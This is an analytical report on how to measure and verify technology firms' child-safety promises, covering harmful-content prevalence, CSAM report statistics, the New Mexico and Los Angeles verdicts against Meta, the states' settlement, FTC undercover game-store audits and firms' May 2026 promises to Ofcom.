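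Recommendation systems show people more of what they have watched, so some children see more harmful posts than others. Suppose the prevalence is 0.05% and all the harmful views go to 5% of children. A survey would find that only 5% had seen anything harmful, but each of those children would have seen 14 harmful posts in a week. The prevalence would be the same if the harmful views were spread evenly. To describe the risk properly, a firm would publish the prevalence, the share of children affected, and the number of harmful posts seen by the worst-affected 1%.

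The gap is also wider because a prevalence estimate counts only what breaks the firm's rules, while a child may report anything upsetting. Meta said that some of what the young testers had flagged was "unobjectionable" or resembled humour from a PG-13 film. Estimates based on views of posts also leave out private messages, where much bullying and unwanted sexual contact happen. Surveys have errors too, because children forget things and disagree about what counts as harmful. The questions therefore have to be worded the same way in each survey.

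Moderation statistics can also mislead, because they may cover only the content a firm caught. Kentucky's complaint quotes an internal TikTok message that called the company's moderation metrics "largely misleading" because they "do not account for the content that we miss". TikTok's separate estimates of what it missed, which it called "leakage", included 35.71% of content that normalised paedophilia, 39.13% of content showing physical abuse of minors and 100% of content fetishising minors.

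These percentages may come from small samples, so they may be less precise than they look. The smallest sample that gives 39.13% is 23 items, of which TikTok would have missed nine, and a sample of one missed video would give 100%. The estimates are good evidence that TikTok knew it was missing some of this content, but weaker evidence of how much it missed.

### Counting reports of child sexual abuse material

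US law does not require firms to search for CSAM, but they must report what they become aware of to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs. News stories often treat the number of reports as a measure of abuse. It is the product of several things:

$$\text{reports} = \text{accounts} \times \text{incidents per account} \times \text{share detected} \times \text{reports per detected incident}$$

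Suppose a service has 1,000 incidents of abuse a year, detects 20% of them and files 200 reports. It then installs a better scanner that detects 60%, and incidents fall to 800. The service now files 480 reports, more than twice as many, even though abuse has fallen by a fifth.

Low report counts are just as ambiguous. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (Grimm, 2024) recorded 267 reports from Apple in 2023. Meta filed more than 84% of all firms' reports in every year from 2019. Meta scanned users' uploads for CSAM and Apple did not, so treating fewer reports as a sign of safety would rank Apple above Meta even though Apple was not looking for the material.

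Grimm found that the total had grown roughly linearly since 2014, by about 3.9 million reports a year, and named growth in social media accounts as the likely main cause. But reports per 1,000 accounts also rose, from about one to almost eight. If that rate had stayed at one, the latest total would have been about an eighth as large, so growth in accounts cannot explain most of the increase. The rest must come from more abuse, better detection, more duplicates or a lower threshold for reporting, and the published totals don't show how much each contributed.

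The reports also cover very different events. Meta studied 150 accounts that it had reported and judged that more than 75% showed no malicious intent. Some users had shared material in outrage or as a tasteless joke, and some were teenagers exchanging images consensually. The sample was small, and Meta classified it itself. Sharing an image of abuse also harms the child in it whatever the sender's motive. But catching predators and stopping people from forwarding shocking videos could reduce the number of reports by the same amount, with very different benefits to children.

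Grimm also checked the accuracy of firms' published figures by comparing them with the clearinghouse's counts. Seven firms published enough data: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Pinterest, Reddit, Snap and Aylo, the owner of Pornhub. In 25 of 27 yearly comparisons, the two figures differed by less than 5%. Grimm had originally set a tolerance of 1% but still considered the firms' figures reasonably accurate. They were more often too low than too high, though the average shortfall was only 1.2% without the two outliers.

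Pinterest's figure for one year was about 16% too high. The other outlier was Pornhub in 2020, when the clearinghouse counted about three times as many reports as the company did. Pornhub said it had sent the same reports several times "in an abundance of caution". Grimm found no other firm that had acknowledged and explained such a discrepancy.

Meta was not among the seven, because it published how many pictures and videos it had acted on but not how many reports it had filed. The comparison therefore covers less than 16% of all reports in any year. Grimm also checked Meta's data by comparing each quarterly file with the one before. Figures for past quarters should change only when a firm corrects them. In seven consecutive files, from the third quarter of 2021 to the first quarter of 2023, an average of 3.6% of the earlier entries had changed, with no visible pattern or explanation. Ernst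 & Young, an accounting firm, had reviewed one quarter in that period and found Meta's controls effective. Grimm could not work out from TikTok's data how many videos the company had removed as CSAM.

Grimm used to work at Meta and has accused it of inflating advertising figures, so readers may want to check the criticism of Meta using the data and code Grimm published. The good result for the seven firms shows only that their bookkeeping was honest, because they and the clearinghouse were counting the same messages. Neither count includes abuse that nobody detected. Meta publishes prevalence figures for other kinds of harmful content but had published none for CSAM.

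### What would show an effect on harm

Comparing children before and after a change can't show what would have happened without it. After the UK's Online Safety Act took effect, families told the charity Internet Matters that they saw more safety features, but the charity found no major improvement in children's safety, according to Digital Watch's *Online Safety Act brings progress, but UK children still face harm online*. Children's exposure to harm in Ofcom's surveys also barely changed. The law may have failed, or it may have prevented an increase. These results can't separate the two explanations, because the duties covered the whole country at once and left no similar group of UK children without them for comparison.

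Firms can solve this problem more easily than anyone else, because they can turn a protection on for a random half of teenagers' accounts and later ask both halves the same questions about bad experiences. TikTok's experiment shows that a firm can measure a safety feature's effect, but the published result is in minutes of use. Sky's change had a comparison group, but the results cover only take-up. A randomized trial could also test Meta's claims that its protected accounts reduce sensitive content and unwanted contact. Friends complicate such trials, because a child without the protection may benefit when classmates have it. Randomly assigning whole schools or towns would reduce this effect.

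Outside researchers can study a protection's effects when a company launches it in some places before others. In 2024, Meta planned to launch Teen Accounts in the UK before the EU. A survey of British and Irish teenagers that September and again in late November could have compared children who had the new settings with similar children who mostly did not. The gap lasted only weeks, so researchers would have needed to have the survey ready before Meta's announcement.

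In December 2026, Meta is introducing the first protections in the US from its settlement with the attorneys general, and it will add more in 2027 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*). Researchers could also survey teenagers in the US and Canada before and after each 2027 launch, provided that Meta does not extend the changes to Canada at the same time.

The fewer teenagers use a protection, the larger a survey must be to detect its effect. One of the December changes, for example, will let teenagers choose a feed that contains only posts from accounts they follow. Suppose 20% of teenagers report a bad experience each week, and the new feed would cut that to 18% if everyone used it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a survey would need about 6,000 teenagers who are offered the feed and 6,000 who aren't. If only one in ten of those offered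 the feed chose it, the rate would fall by just 0.2 percentage points, and the survey would need about 625,000 in each group. Surveys are therefore much better suited to measuring protections that are on by default, such as the settlement's two-hour daily limit.

For opt-in tools, researchers can randomise the invitation instead. Suppose a firm sends a random half of parents a simple link for setting up supervision. Take-up is 25% among families that receive the link and 5% among those that don't, and the share of teenagers reporting unwanted contact is 19% and 20% respectively. The link raised take-up by 20 percentage points and lowered reports of unwanted contact by one point, so supervision reduced them by about five points ($1/0.20$) among the families that set it up because of the link. Because chance decided who received the link, the estimate holds even though involved parents are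 more likely to accept. It assumes that the link had no other effect, such as prompting a useful conversation at home.

The settlement may give outsiders some of the data they need. An independent auditor will have access to relevant company data, systems and staff, and the public will see summaries of the findings, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The auditor's job is to check Meta's compliance, not to measure harm. IAPP reported that Meta has also said it will set up an independent research foundation and share data with it from users who consent. Teenagers who consent may differ from those who refuse, so the foundation should survey a random sample of both groups and compare their answers.

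## Using company documents, verdicts and settlements as evidence

Firms seldom publish embarrassing figures, but a lawsuit can force them to hand those figures over. The public knows that only 1.8% of teenagers used Take a Break because lawyers showed an internal document to a jury. Court records are often the best source on what a firm knew when it made a promise. But each side in a lawsuit chooses which evidence to present, so a researcher should check what kind of record a claim rests on before deciding how much to trust it.

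### How much each kind of record proves

The table runs from the weakest to the strongest evidence that a firm's public statement was false.

| Record | What it establishes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation in a complaint | What the plaintiff hopes to prove | Nobody has tested it yet |
| Settlement without admission | What the firm will pay and change | Innocent firms settle too |
| Document quoted in a brief | Somebody at the firm wrote those words | The other side chose the words and left out the rest |
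| Sworn testimony | What a witness will say under threat of perjury | Memory, loyalty and resentment |
| Full exhibit | Who wrote what, when, and on what data | It may be one employee's opinion |
| Jury finding | Jurors who heard both sides thought the claim more likely true than not | Juries give no reasons |
| Judge's findings after a trial | The same, with reasons and references to the evidence | A higher court may overturn them |

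Rulings before a trial are easy to overrate. In June 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to throw out the states' case against Meta (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). A judge deciding such a motion must read the evidence in the way that most favours the side resisting it, so her refusal means only that a jury could reasonably believe the states, not that she found they were right. The Kentucky judge who let the case over TikTok's 60-minute prompt proceed assumed even more in the state's favour. The June order did settle one point. Nobody disputed that Meta had not followed the notice and parental-consent rules of the children's privacy law, though whether those rules applied to Meta was left for the trial.

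The ranking also depends on the question. One employee wrote in a message that "IG is a drug" and that Mosseri "freaked out" at the mention of dopamine. The message is weak evidence that Instagram is addictive, but better evidence that somebody had raised the worry with Mosseri. A researcher would need its date to know whether this happened before he told Congress in 2021 that he didn't believe research suggested the products were addictive. A 2019 email to Zuckerberg, copied to Mosseri, is more useful here. It contained statistics on "problematic use", Meta's term for use that people feel they can't control and that disrupts their lives. Zuckerberg later agreed under oath that Meta knew such use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users. Because this testimony hurts his own side, it deserves more weight than testimony that helps Meta.

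Quoted documents also need to be checked against the full exhibit. According to an internal document cited in the same order, tools such as Quiet Mode and Take a Break "served as proof points but weren't effective at reducing behaviors". The order puts the names of the two tools in square brackets, so someone other than the document's author supplied them. The claim fits the low usage figures and may well be right, but only the full exhibit can show which tools the author meant. Another document places Teen Accounts within a "public affairs strategy". This is evidence of a motive, but it doesn't show that the feature failed, because a feature can both win parents over and protect their children.

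### Strikes and private accounts

A brief by school districts and other plaintiffs in the Oakland litigation became public in November 2025. Two of its allegations directly concern child-safety rules.

The first comes from Vaishnavi Jayakumar, a former head of safety and well-being at Instagram. Jayakumar testified that in 2020 Meta suspended an account for prostitution and sexual solicitation only at its 17th violation. The plaintiffs said an internal document confirmed this, and described it as a 17-strike rule for sex trafficking. The two descriptions are not quite the same, since solicitation covers much besides trafficking.

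Meta's published rules at the time banned sexual exploitation and solicitation. But banning a kind of post is not the same as promising to remove the account behind it, so a 17-strike threshold would not have broken the rules as worded. The plaintiffs objected that Meta had never told parents how many strikes it allowed. Most parents would surely have assumed a far lower number. Meta replied that the brief relied on cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions, and that it now removes accounts as soon as they are flagged for sex trafficking, though its current policy does not establish what the policy was in 2020.

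The second allegation is that Meta delayed making teenagers' accounts private by default. According to the brief, Meta's researchers recommended the change in 2019. The plaintiffs wrote that Meta knew it would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day. They also cited a 2020 estimate by Meta's growth team that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year if it made the change.

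| Date | Inside Meta, according to the brief | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Researchers recommend a private default | – |
| 2020 | Growth team estimates the loss of users; no launch | – |
| March 2021 | – | Instagram encourages teenagers to choose a private account when they sign up |
| July 2021 | – | Private by default for new users under 16 |
| September 2024 | – | Private by default for all under-16s, and for 16- and 17-year-olds who newly sign up |

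Nothing in the right-hand column was false. Anyone opening a test account in April 2021 would have seen the encouragement Instagram had announced. But parents could not have known that Meta had allegedly worked out what it would lose by introducing the stronger protection and then delayed it.

At 5.4 million a day, the unwanted interactions would total almost two billion a year, or about 1,300 for every teenage user Meta expected to lose. The brief makes that look like an easy choice, but much depends on what counted as "unwanted". If most were follow requests from strangers rather than sexual messages, the delay would look less serious. Meta gave the same answer as before and pointed to Teen Accounts as proof that it had made real changes.

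Estimates like these are also valuable because outsiders normally have to guess how much a firm would lose by keeping a promise, whereas here the growth team had quantified it. Instagram had a lot to lose from a private default, so Meta's eventual adoption of it is more informative than another page of advice for parents.

### What the New Mexico jury decided

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, after state agents had posed as children online and recorded the sexual solicitations they received. The jury considered whether specific statements about safety by Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Davis had misled users, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety*. Jurors also worked through a checklist of things that Meta had allegedly failed to disclose:

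- the trouble it had enforcing its ban on under-13s
- how common posts about teenage suicide were
- the part its algorithms played in promoting sensational or harmful content.

Meta's lawyers answered that the company discloses risks and admits that some bad material gets through. On 24 March 2026 the jury found against Meta on two counts, for false or misleading statements and for "unconscionable" practices that took advantage of children's inexperience.

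The figure of 75,000 violations invites a misreading. It is not a count of false statements. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes the instruction that the jurors received. They had to count the under-18s in the state who had used Meta's platforms because nobody had told them enough about the alleged risks, or who would have stayed away had they known. KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026) gives the number they settled on, which was 37,500. The penalty followed from that:

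$$37{,}500 \text{ users} \times 2 \text{ counts} \times \$5{,}000 = \$375 \text{ million}$$

Half of the sum, $187.5 million, is therefore for misleading statements, and the other half is for practices that would have been unlawful even if Meta had never said it was safe.

The verdict is good evidence that Meta misled a substantial number of young users, but the jury's count of 37,500 is poor evidence of exactly how many. The state had asked for the maximum penalty for every monthly teenage user, more than $2 billion in all. KANW reported 207,800 such users and Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* reported 208,700, so one of them probably swapped two digits. The jury counted about 18% of these users on either figure. KANW also described 37,500 as a quarter of New Mexico's teenagers, which implies about 150,000 teenagers, fewer than the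 users for whom the state wanted penalties. Perhaps the state's figure counted accounts, since many teenagers have more than one. A juror, Linda Payton, told reporters that the jury had compromised on the number of teenagers but thought each child was worth the maximum penalty.

### The judge's decision and the appeals

Judge Biedscheid heard the second phase without a jury in May. On 6 August he ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal term for an unreasonable interference with rights that everybody shares, such as the right to clean air.

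The judge's decision is relevant to promises mainly because of what it says about disclosure. In 2021 Zuckerberg called Meta's regular reports on the prevalence of harmful content a "model". The judge found that the reports did not adequately inform the public of the risks to young users or correct Meta's misrepresentations. The home page of Meta's website had no direct link to the section containing the reports. In the app, users had to open a menu, then the help pages, then the community guidelines, and Meta did not show them the reports when they signed up. Disclosure of this kind resembles an opt-in tool, which may work perfectly but only for the few people who find it.

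Readers of such a decision should separate the judge's findings from the evidence he only recorded. As part of the evidence for his ruling, he recorded an expert's testimony that people inside Meta considered autoplay and endless scroll "dark patterns". The ruling itself is his statement that the court "finds" that Meta built features to optimise engagement and that these harmed teenagers.

Even evidence that a judge relies on can lack a comparison. According to an internal document from June 2019, teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers". Whether this figure is damning depends on how often Instagram recommended teenagers to other adults. A share of 5% would mean the system was steering groomers towards children, while 25% would mean it was recommending teenagers to adults in general, which calls for a different remedy.

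Meta must pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening. The judge shortened the state's proposed 15-year plan because he thought it went beyond existing harm. *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he also refused to order changes to features used across the industry, such as infinite scroll, and left these to lawmakers. Meta said it would appeal both this decision and the March verdict, so either may still change.

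A winning party's summary can overstate what the court ordered, so it can't substitute for the ruling. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) lists "rigorous age verification" among the reforms the state had won, but according to a note at the foot of the same page, the judge stopped short of requiring hard age verification.

### The Los Angeles verdict

A second trial ended in the same week. A 20-year-old woman, whom her lawyers called Kaley, had sued Meta and YouTube in a Los Angeles state court over features that she said addicted her as a child. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial (Ortutay and Huamani, 2026, *Yes, Mark Zuckerberg's social media products are harmful for children*). On 25 March the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. The damages came to $6 million, with Meta responsible for 70%. Both companies said they would appeal.

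The case matters to the thousands of people with similar lawsuits, but it adds less to the record on promises. The jury had to decide whether the companies had been careless in designing their products and in warning users. A firm could win or lose such a case regardless of whether it had made or kept any safety promises. Kaley's injuries also cannot show how often such harm occurs, because she was one person, whom the court had selected for a test case.

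### Checkable statements and sales talk

The June ruling in the states' case comes closest to coding promises. The states had collected more than 100 statements by Meta that they considered deceptive. Meta argued that 62 of these were "puffery", the legal term for sales talk too general for a reasonable customer to rely on.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers declined to decide which statements were puffery, noting that neither side had given her a full list. She referred to her October 2024 decision, in which she had held that some statements might be vague enough to count as puffery, while others could deceive in context. Her reasoning on Meta's other arguments still shows how a court assesses such statements.

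Judging whether a company's statement was false begins with what an ordinary person would take it to mean. Meta argued that its denials of addictiveness could not be false because the main psychiatric manuals do not list social media addiction. The judge replied that the statements had not mentioned a diagnosis. A reasonable listener could take them to mean that Meta had not designed its apps in ways that make teenagers use them compulsively and harmfully, and internal documents can contradict that claim.

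The next step is to ask whether a statement's meaning is plain enough to do without a survey of how people understood it. "I disagree with calling our products addictive" is plain enough. Meta cited a case about pet food labelled "biologically appropriate", in which the plaintiff needed evidence of how buyers understood the phrase because they would not obviously take it as a promise that the food was free of the chemical BPA.

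A court also considers who was speaking, what that person knew, and who was listening. Meta argued that Mosseri's statement "I don't believe the research suggests that our products are addictive" was a protected opinion. The judge let the states' challenge to it proceed, partly because the speakers may have seen internal research suggesting otherwise, and an opinion can mislead if the speaker has reason to doubt it. She also rejected Meta's argument that remarks to Congress were immune, because the states had evidence that Meta later spread such remarks to the public.

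The table below shows roughly how this reasoning applies to five of the statements in the order. The last column is an inference from that reasoning, because the judge did not rule on any of the statements individually.

| Speaker and occasion | Substance | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta to the BBC, 2018 | Wanting something to be addictive plays no part in design "at no stage" | Design papers that discuss how to bring about compulsive use |
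| Mosseri to Congress, 2021 | Research doesn't suggest the products are addictive | Research that he had been sent |
| Davis to Congress, 2021 | Holding people's attention for longer is "not actually how we build our products" | Internal targets for time spent |
| Sheryl Sandberg, then a Meta executive, on an earnings call | Meta has to keep people safe, "and we are" | Little, until someone defines "safe" |
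| Zuckerberg, 2021 | The apps help people stay connected to those they care about | Almost nothing |

The first claim is the easiest to test because "at no stage" allows no exceptions, so a single document could refute it. The last claim is true of so many users that no finding about harm could make it false.

The coding scheme used for Teen Accounts scores each claim separately and excludes vague ones from the hit rate. Judge Gonzalez Rogers, by contrast, was unwilling to take the statements one at a time, because the states alleged a scheme in which the statements worked together. She has a point, since a parent who has just read "peace of mind" may interpret the precise claim that follows more generously than its wording allows. Researchers should still score claims separately so that they have something to count, but they should keep the surrounding text.

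The ruling has a major limitation as evidence. To defeat Meta's motion on deception, the states needed only one statement that a jury might find false, so the decision doesn't settle whether the other hundred or so were false. The trial was supposed to settle that, but it ended in its second week.

### What the states' settlement requires

On 26 August 2026 Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, as JURIST reported. Judge Gonzalez Rogers has since approved the main agreement (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*).

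Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion only if its large rivals adopt similar protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). Calvert names the rivals as TikTok and YouTube's owner, Google, and adds that each would also have to pay about $5.3 billion. The rules for Meta's users would then become stricter too. According to the California Attorney General, the daily limit would fall from two hours to one, and the overnight block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. instead of midnight to 6 a.m.

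The independent auditor will check Meta's compliance, but the terms differ in how much anyone else can see.

| Term | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| Two-hour daily limit and overnight block, which only a parent can lift | Yes, with test accounts |
| No notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours | Yes, with test accounts |
| No like counts and no cosmetic-surgery filters for under-18s | Yes, with test accounts |
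| A response to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours | Only by sampling; the auditor needs Meta's records |
| Detection of under-18s and removal of under-13s | Hardly, because outsiders don't know whom Meta has missed |
| No false or misleading statements about safety features | Yes, by comparing statements with the product |

Only the 90% target has a pass mark, and it measures the speed of replies. A quick reply can leave the problem unsolved, as it did on Arto, so the auditor should also sample the replies and record what happened to the content.

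The ban on misleading statements may do the most to make future promises informative. A false claim about a safety feature would break a court order, so the states would not have to build a new deception case. Under the scheme used to code the 2024 announcement, every specific claim Meta makes about its safety features in these states counts as carrying a penalty for as long as the order lasts, which Calvert puts at ten years.

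The settlement is weak evidence about Meta's past conduct, because settling could have made financial sense even for a firm confident of winning. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). The four states at trial wanted about $200 billion. The $17.1 billion settlement is 8.6% of that, so a company that saw a one-in-eleven chance of losing the full amount would have expected to pay less by settling, even before counting legal fees or the other states' claims. A company certain that it had done nothing wrong might still put the risk of an adverse verdict that high. The evidence emerging at the trial may also have pushed Meta to settle. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, cited that evidence when he told Bansal and Hendrix that Zuckerberg "saw the hammer coming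 down".

### Why enforcement is a biased measure

It is tempting to rank firms by the number of cases they have lost. Such a ranking would measure several things besides broken promises.

A company's size affects whether it gets sued, because a state with a limited budget will prefer a defendant that can pay. Meta was the only defendant in the Oakland trial, although Judge Biedscheid found in the New Mexico case that teenagers use other apps more. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 73% of US teenagers used YouTube daily and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. New Mexico's own designated witness testified that Snapchat is the main app criminals use for sextortion, in which they threaten to release a victim's intimate images. The state did have other reasons to pick Meta. School staff testified that Instagram caused them more trouble than other apps, and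 the judge believed them.

A likelihood ratio also helps in interpreting lawsuits. It is the rate at which firms that broke a promise are sued, divided by the rate for firms that kept it. Suppose large firms are sued over 60% of the promises they break and 30% of those they keep, while small firms are sued over 5% and 0.5%. If half of all promises are broken, the chance that a particular promise was broken changes as follows.

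| | Sued | Not sued |
|---|---|---|
| Large firm | 67% | 36% |
| Small firm | 91% | 49% |

On these invented figures, a lawsuit is stronger evidence of a broken promise when the firm is small, because small firms are rarely sued without cause. The absence of a lawsuit says almost nothing about a small firm, because the chance that it broke the promise stays close to 50%. For a large firm, the absence of a lawsuit is modest evidence that it kept the promise.

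Cases also lag years behind the products they concern. The statements in the June ruling date from 2018 and 2021. New Mexico filed its complaint in 2023, won its verdict in 2026 and now faces appeals. Instagram has meanwhile replaced many of the settings the jury heard about. Limitation periods exclude some older statements altogether, and Meta noted that these periods run from three to five years in several of the states. A list of lost cases drawn up today therefore reflects promises made about five years ago, and the newest services will look clean regardless of their conduct.

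Lawyers also choose which documents to quote. If one internal message in 100,000 is damning, a firm with ten million messages will have 100 damning ones, enough for a long brief even if nearly everyone at the firm was conscientious. The best defence is to prefer documents that report measurements over those that express feelings, and to look for the firm's reply to the same exhibit. Firms that study their users also produce more documents for lawyers to find. One Meta presentation from May 2020, which New Mexico used against the company, drew on nearly 80 of Meta's own studies. A rival that had never studied how teenagers were affected would have had no such presentation to hand over. Treating internal research as a sign of guilt gives firms a reason to stop doing it, and children would be worse off if they did.

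Finally, firms that make more safety claims give plaintiffs more statements to challenge. Suppose each public claim has a 2% chance of leading to a successful deception case, independently of the others. A firm that makes five claims has about a 10% chance of losing at least one case, while a firm that makes 100 has an 87% chance, even though its individual claims are no less reliable. Saying nothing also carries some legal risk, as the checklist of omissions in New Mexico shows, but plaintiffs will usually find it easier to challenge a statement than an omission.

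A fairer method would start with every specific promise that a group of firms made in a given year. A researcher would note which of these promises a court later examined and record the firms' wins as well as their losses. Promises that no court examined would count as unknown, rather than as kept or broken.

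## Tracking promises over time and under outside pressure

Courts usually examine a promise years after a firm made it. Repeated inspections can show whether the firm is still keeping it, and whether a deadline or a threatened penalty makes a difference. In child safety, the clearest long series of such inspections covers a promise that American shops largely kept.

### Undercover shoppers in game stores

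The US games industry's rating board rates games M, for "Mature", if it considers them suitable for people aged 17 and over. Large retailers had policies against selling these games to younger customers without a parent present. The Federal Trade Commission tested whether shops followed the policies by sending in 13- to 16-year-olds to try to buy an M-rated game.

| When the teenagers shopped | Share able to buy |
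|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| October 2005 to January 2006 | 42% |
| 2008 | 20% |
| 2009 | 20% |
| November 2010 to January 2011 | 13% |
| April to June 2012 | 13% |

The last two surveys often carry the dates 2011 and 2013, when the commission published them.

Part of the fall probably reflects a change in which shops the teenagers visited. In 2005–06, 100 of the 406 stores were local or regional sellers. These sold to 63% of the teenagers who visited them, while national retailers sold to 35%. The last two surveys covered only national and regional chains, so the like-for-like fall after 2005 is closer to 22 percentage points (from 35% to 13%) than to 29 (from 42% to 13%). That is still a large improvement, and it fits with the rise in the share of cashiers who asked the shopper's age, from 24% in 2003 to 50% in 2005–06.

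### Why the shops improved

Repeated audits may not fully explain these results, because the Federal Trade Commission also sent teenagers to buy films and music. It published these comparisons in 2011 and later added the 2012 results.

| Product | 2009 | 2010–11 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-rated games | 20% | 13% | 13% |
| Tickets to R-rated films | 28% | 33% | 24% |
| R-rated films on DVD | 54% | 38% | 30% |
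| Music CDs with a parental warning | 72% | 64% | 47% |

All four rates were lower in 2012 than in 2009, so audits may well have helped everywhere. But audits alone can't explain why games did so much better. At Target, a large general retailer, none of the 37 teenagers who tried to buy an M-rated game in 2012 succeeded, while 51% of those who tried to buy an R-rated DVD did. A parent relying on Target's general reputation would have badly misjudged how well it restricted sales of one product or the other.

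Games retailers were under two further kinds of pressure. Most of the large ones belonged to a council run by the rating board, which sent in its own undercover shoppers, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009). Lawmakers were also threatening games retailers in particular, as in 2005, when California passed a law that would have fined shops for selling violent games to minors. The survey figures can't show which pressure mattered more, because both affected the same shops in the same years.

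There is better evidence that naming individual retailers helped. In 2009 the commission singled out Toys "R" Us, which had sold games to 44% of the commission's undercover shoppers. In the next survey the figure was 10%, or three sales in 31 visits. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop, even though the worst performer in one survey tends to do better in the next. If the chain's true rate had been only 30% in 2009 and had not changed, the probability of three or fewer sales in 31 visits would have been less than 1%. If Toys "R" Us had stayed at 44%, the overall rate in 2010–11 would have been about 17% instead of 13%, so the chain accounts for roughly half of the fall from 20%.

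### After the threat of a law had gone

In June 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down California's law for violating free speech. Lower courts had blocked the law from the start, so retailers had never had to obey it. But if retailers had been refusing sales mainly to prevent such laws, they now had less reason to continue.

The teenagers in one survey shopped in the winter of 2010–11, while the case was before the Supreme Court and the industry had most to gain from a good result. Those in the other shopped in spring 2012, about a year after the ruling. The rate was 13% both times.

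The 2010–11 survey involved 278 attempts to buy a game. If the next survey was about the same size, chance could have hidden a change of up to six percentage points. The commission was also still sending shoppers, so the result can't show whether shops would have kept refusing sales without them. But it counts against the idea that shops kept the promise only because a law was pending.

Retailers also kept the promise mainly where inspectors had been looking. In 2009 the commission tried for the first time to buy M-rated games online with gift cards, which anyone could buy with cash. All six retailers' websites it tried allowed the purchase. Three showed a warning and asked customers to certify their age, but a child could lie. The rating board had not rated most mobile games.

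Keeping the promise also cost shops little, since turning away a 15-year-old loses one sale, or perhaps none if a parent buys the game later. By contrast, Meta's growth team allegedly expected Instagram to lose many teenage users if accounts were private by default. The EU's 2011 retest of social networks found a similar divide, with more sites answering requests for help but few making minors' profiles private. Regular checks seem to work best on promises that don't threaten the business.

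### From defaults to optional tools

Nobody has spent 12 years testing social media firms with one fixed question. The nearest equivalent is a pair of counts by Steve Wood, a former deputy commissioner at the UK's data protection regulator, for a research centre run by the London School of Economics (LSE) and the 5Rights Foundation. *Regulation is working. That might be the problem* (Posos Devrani, 2026) compares the two counts.

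| | 2017–2024 | 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat | 70 platforms, including games and AI services |
| Changes recorded | 128 | 108 |
| Most common kind at the four largest firms | Default-on settings, about half of all changes | Optional tools, led by parental controls |

The last row is the useful comparison because it covers the same four firms in both counts. The totals don't show whether firms sped up or slowed down, because the second count covers far more services over a much shorter period.

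A third of the first 128 changes came in 2021, when the UK's Age-Appropriate Design Code took full effect. The code requires services likely to be used by children to set privacy high by default, and Instagram made new accounts for under-16s private that July. This is decent evidence that a legal deadline gets firms to act, though leaked documents about Instagram's effects on teenagers also brought its head before Congress that year.

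The later shift matters because few parents or children use optional tools. LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026) notes that there is little independently audited evidence of how well many of these tools work or how many people use them.

The shift has two main explanations. The campaign group 5Rights argues in *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children* that weak enforcement has let the largest firms add optional tools while leaving profitable, risky defaults alone. Posos Devrani suggests that these firms may have already built most of their defaults and are now putting effort into features that are easier to announce and harder to verify. A firm can make accounts private by default only once, so some decline in new defaults was inevitable.

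But the large firms still had defaults to change. Until this autumn Snapchat suggested new contacts to children in the UK, and Wood's own example of a default is switching off autoplay, the feature that starts the next video automatically. A better count would list the protective defaults a service could adopt and record how many each firm still lacked.

At smaller and newer services, by contrast, most of the recorded changes were still default-on, particularly age assurance. Of the 70 platforms, 46 used at least one form of age assurance, while 11 relied only on users stating their own age. These figures don't measure how well the checks work. In research by Internet Matters that Posos Devrani cites, almost half of children thought age checks were easy to get round, and about a third said they had done it.

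Wood's method also limits what the counts can show. He collected announcements and policies and asked the firms for more information, but only five platforms replied, and several large ones said they lacked the resources, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives*. The counts also give making accounts private by default for millions of teenagers the same weight as adding a page to a parents' dashboard.

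### What firms promised Ofcom in May 2026

The promises Ofcom obtained in May 2026 are a more direct test of outside pressure, because the regulator named the firms, published a summary of each firm's answer and set some dates. The table lists the main new measures in Ofcom's report, except promises to notify the regulator about risk assessments.

| Firm | Promise | How it reaches children | Date |
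|---|---|---|---|
| Snap | No suggestions that children connect with strangers, or adult strangers with children | Default-on, UK only | End of summer |
| Snap | Age checks for all UK users | Required | Over the summer |
| Meta | New setting for teenagers' connection lists on Instagram | Unclear | Plan by mid-June |
| Meta | AI to detect sexualised conversations between adults and teenagers | Runs automatically | Plan by mid-June |
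| Meta | Instagram's "13+" content setting extended to Facebook | Default-on | Plan by mid-June |
| Roblox | New account types for ages 5 to 8 and 9 to 15 | Default-on | June |
| Roblox | Only games suited to the child's age suggested | Default-on | None |
| Roblox | A switch for parents to turn off direct chat for under-16s | Opt-in | None |

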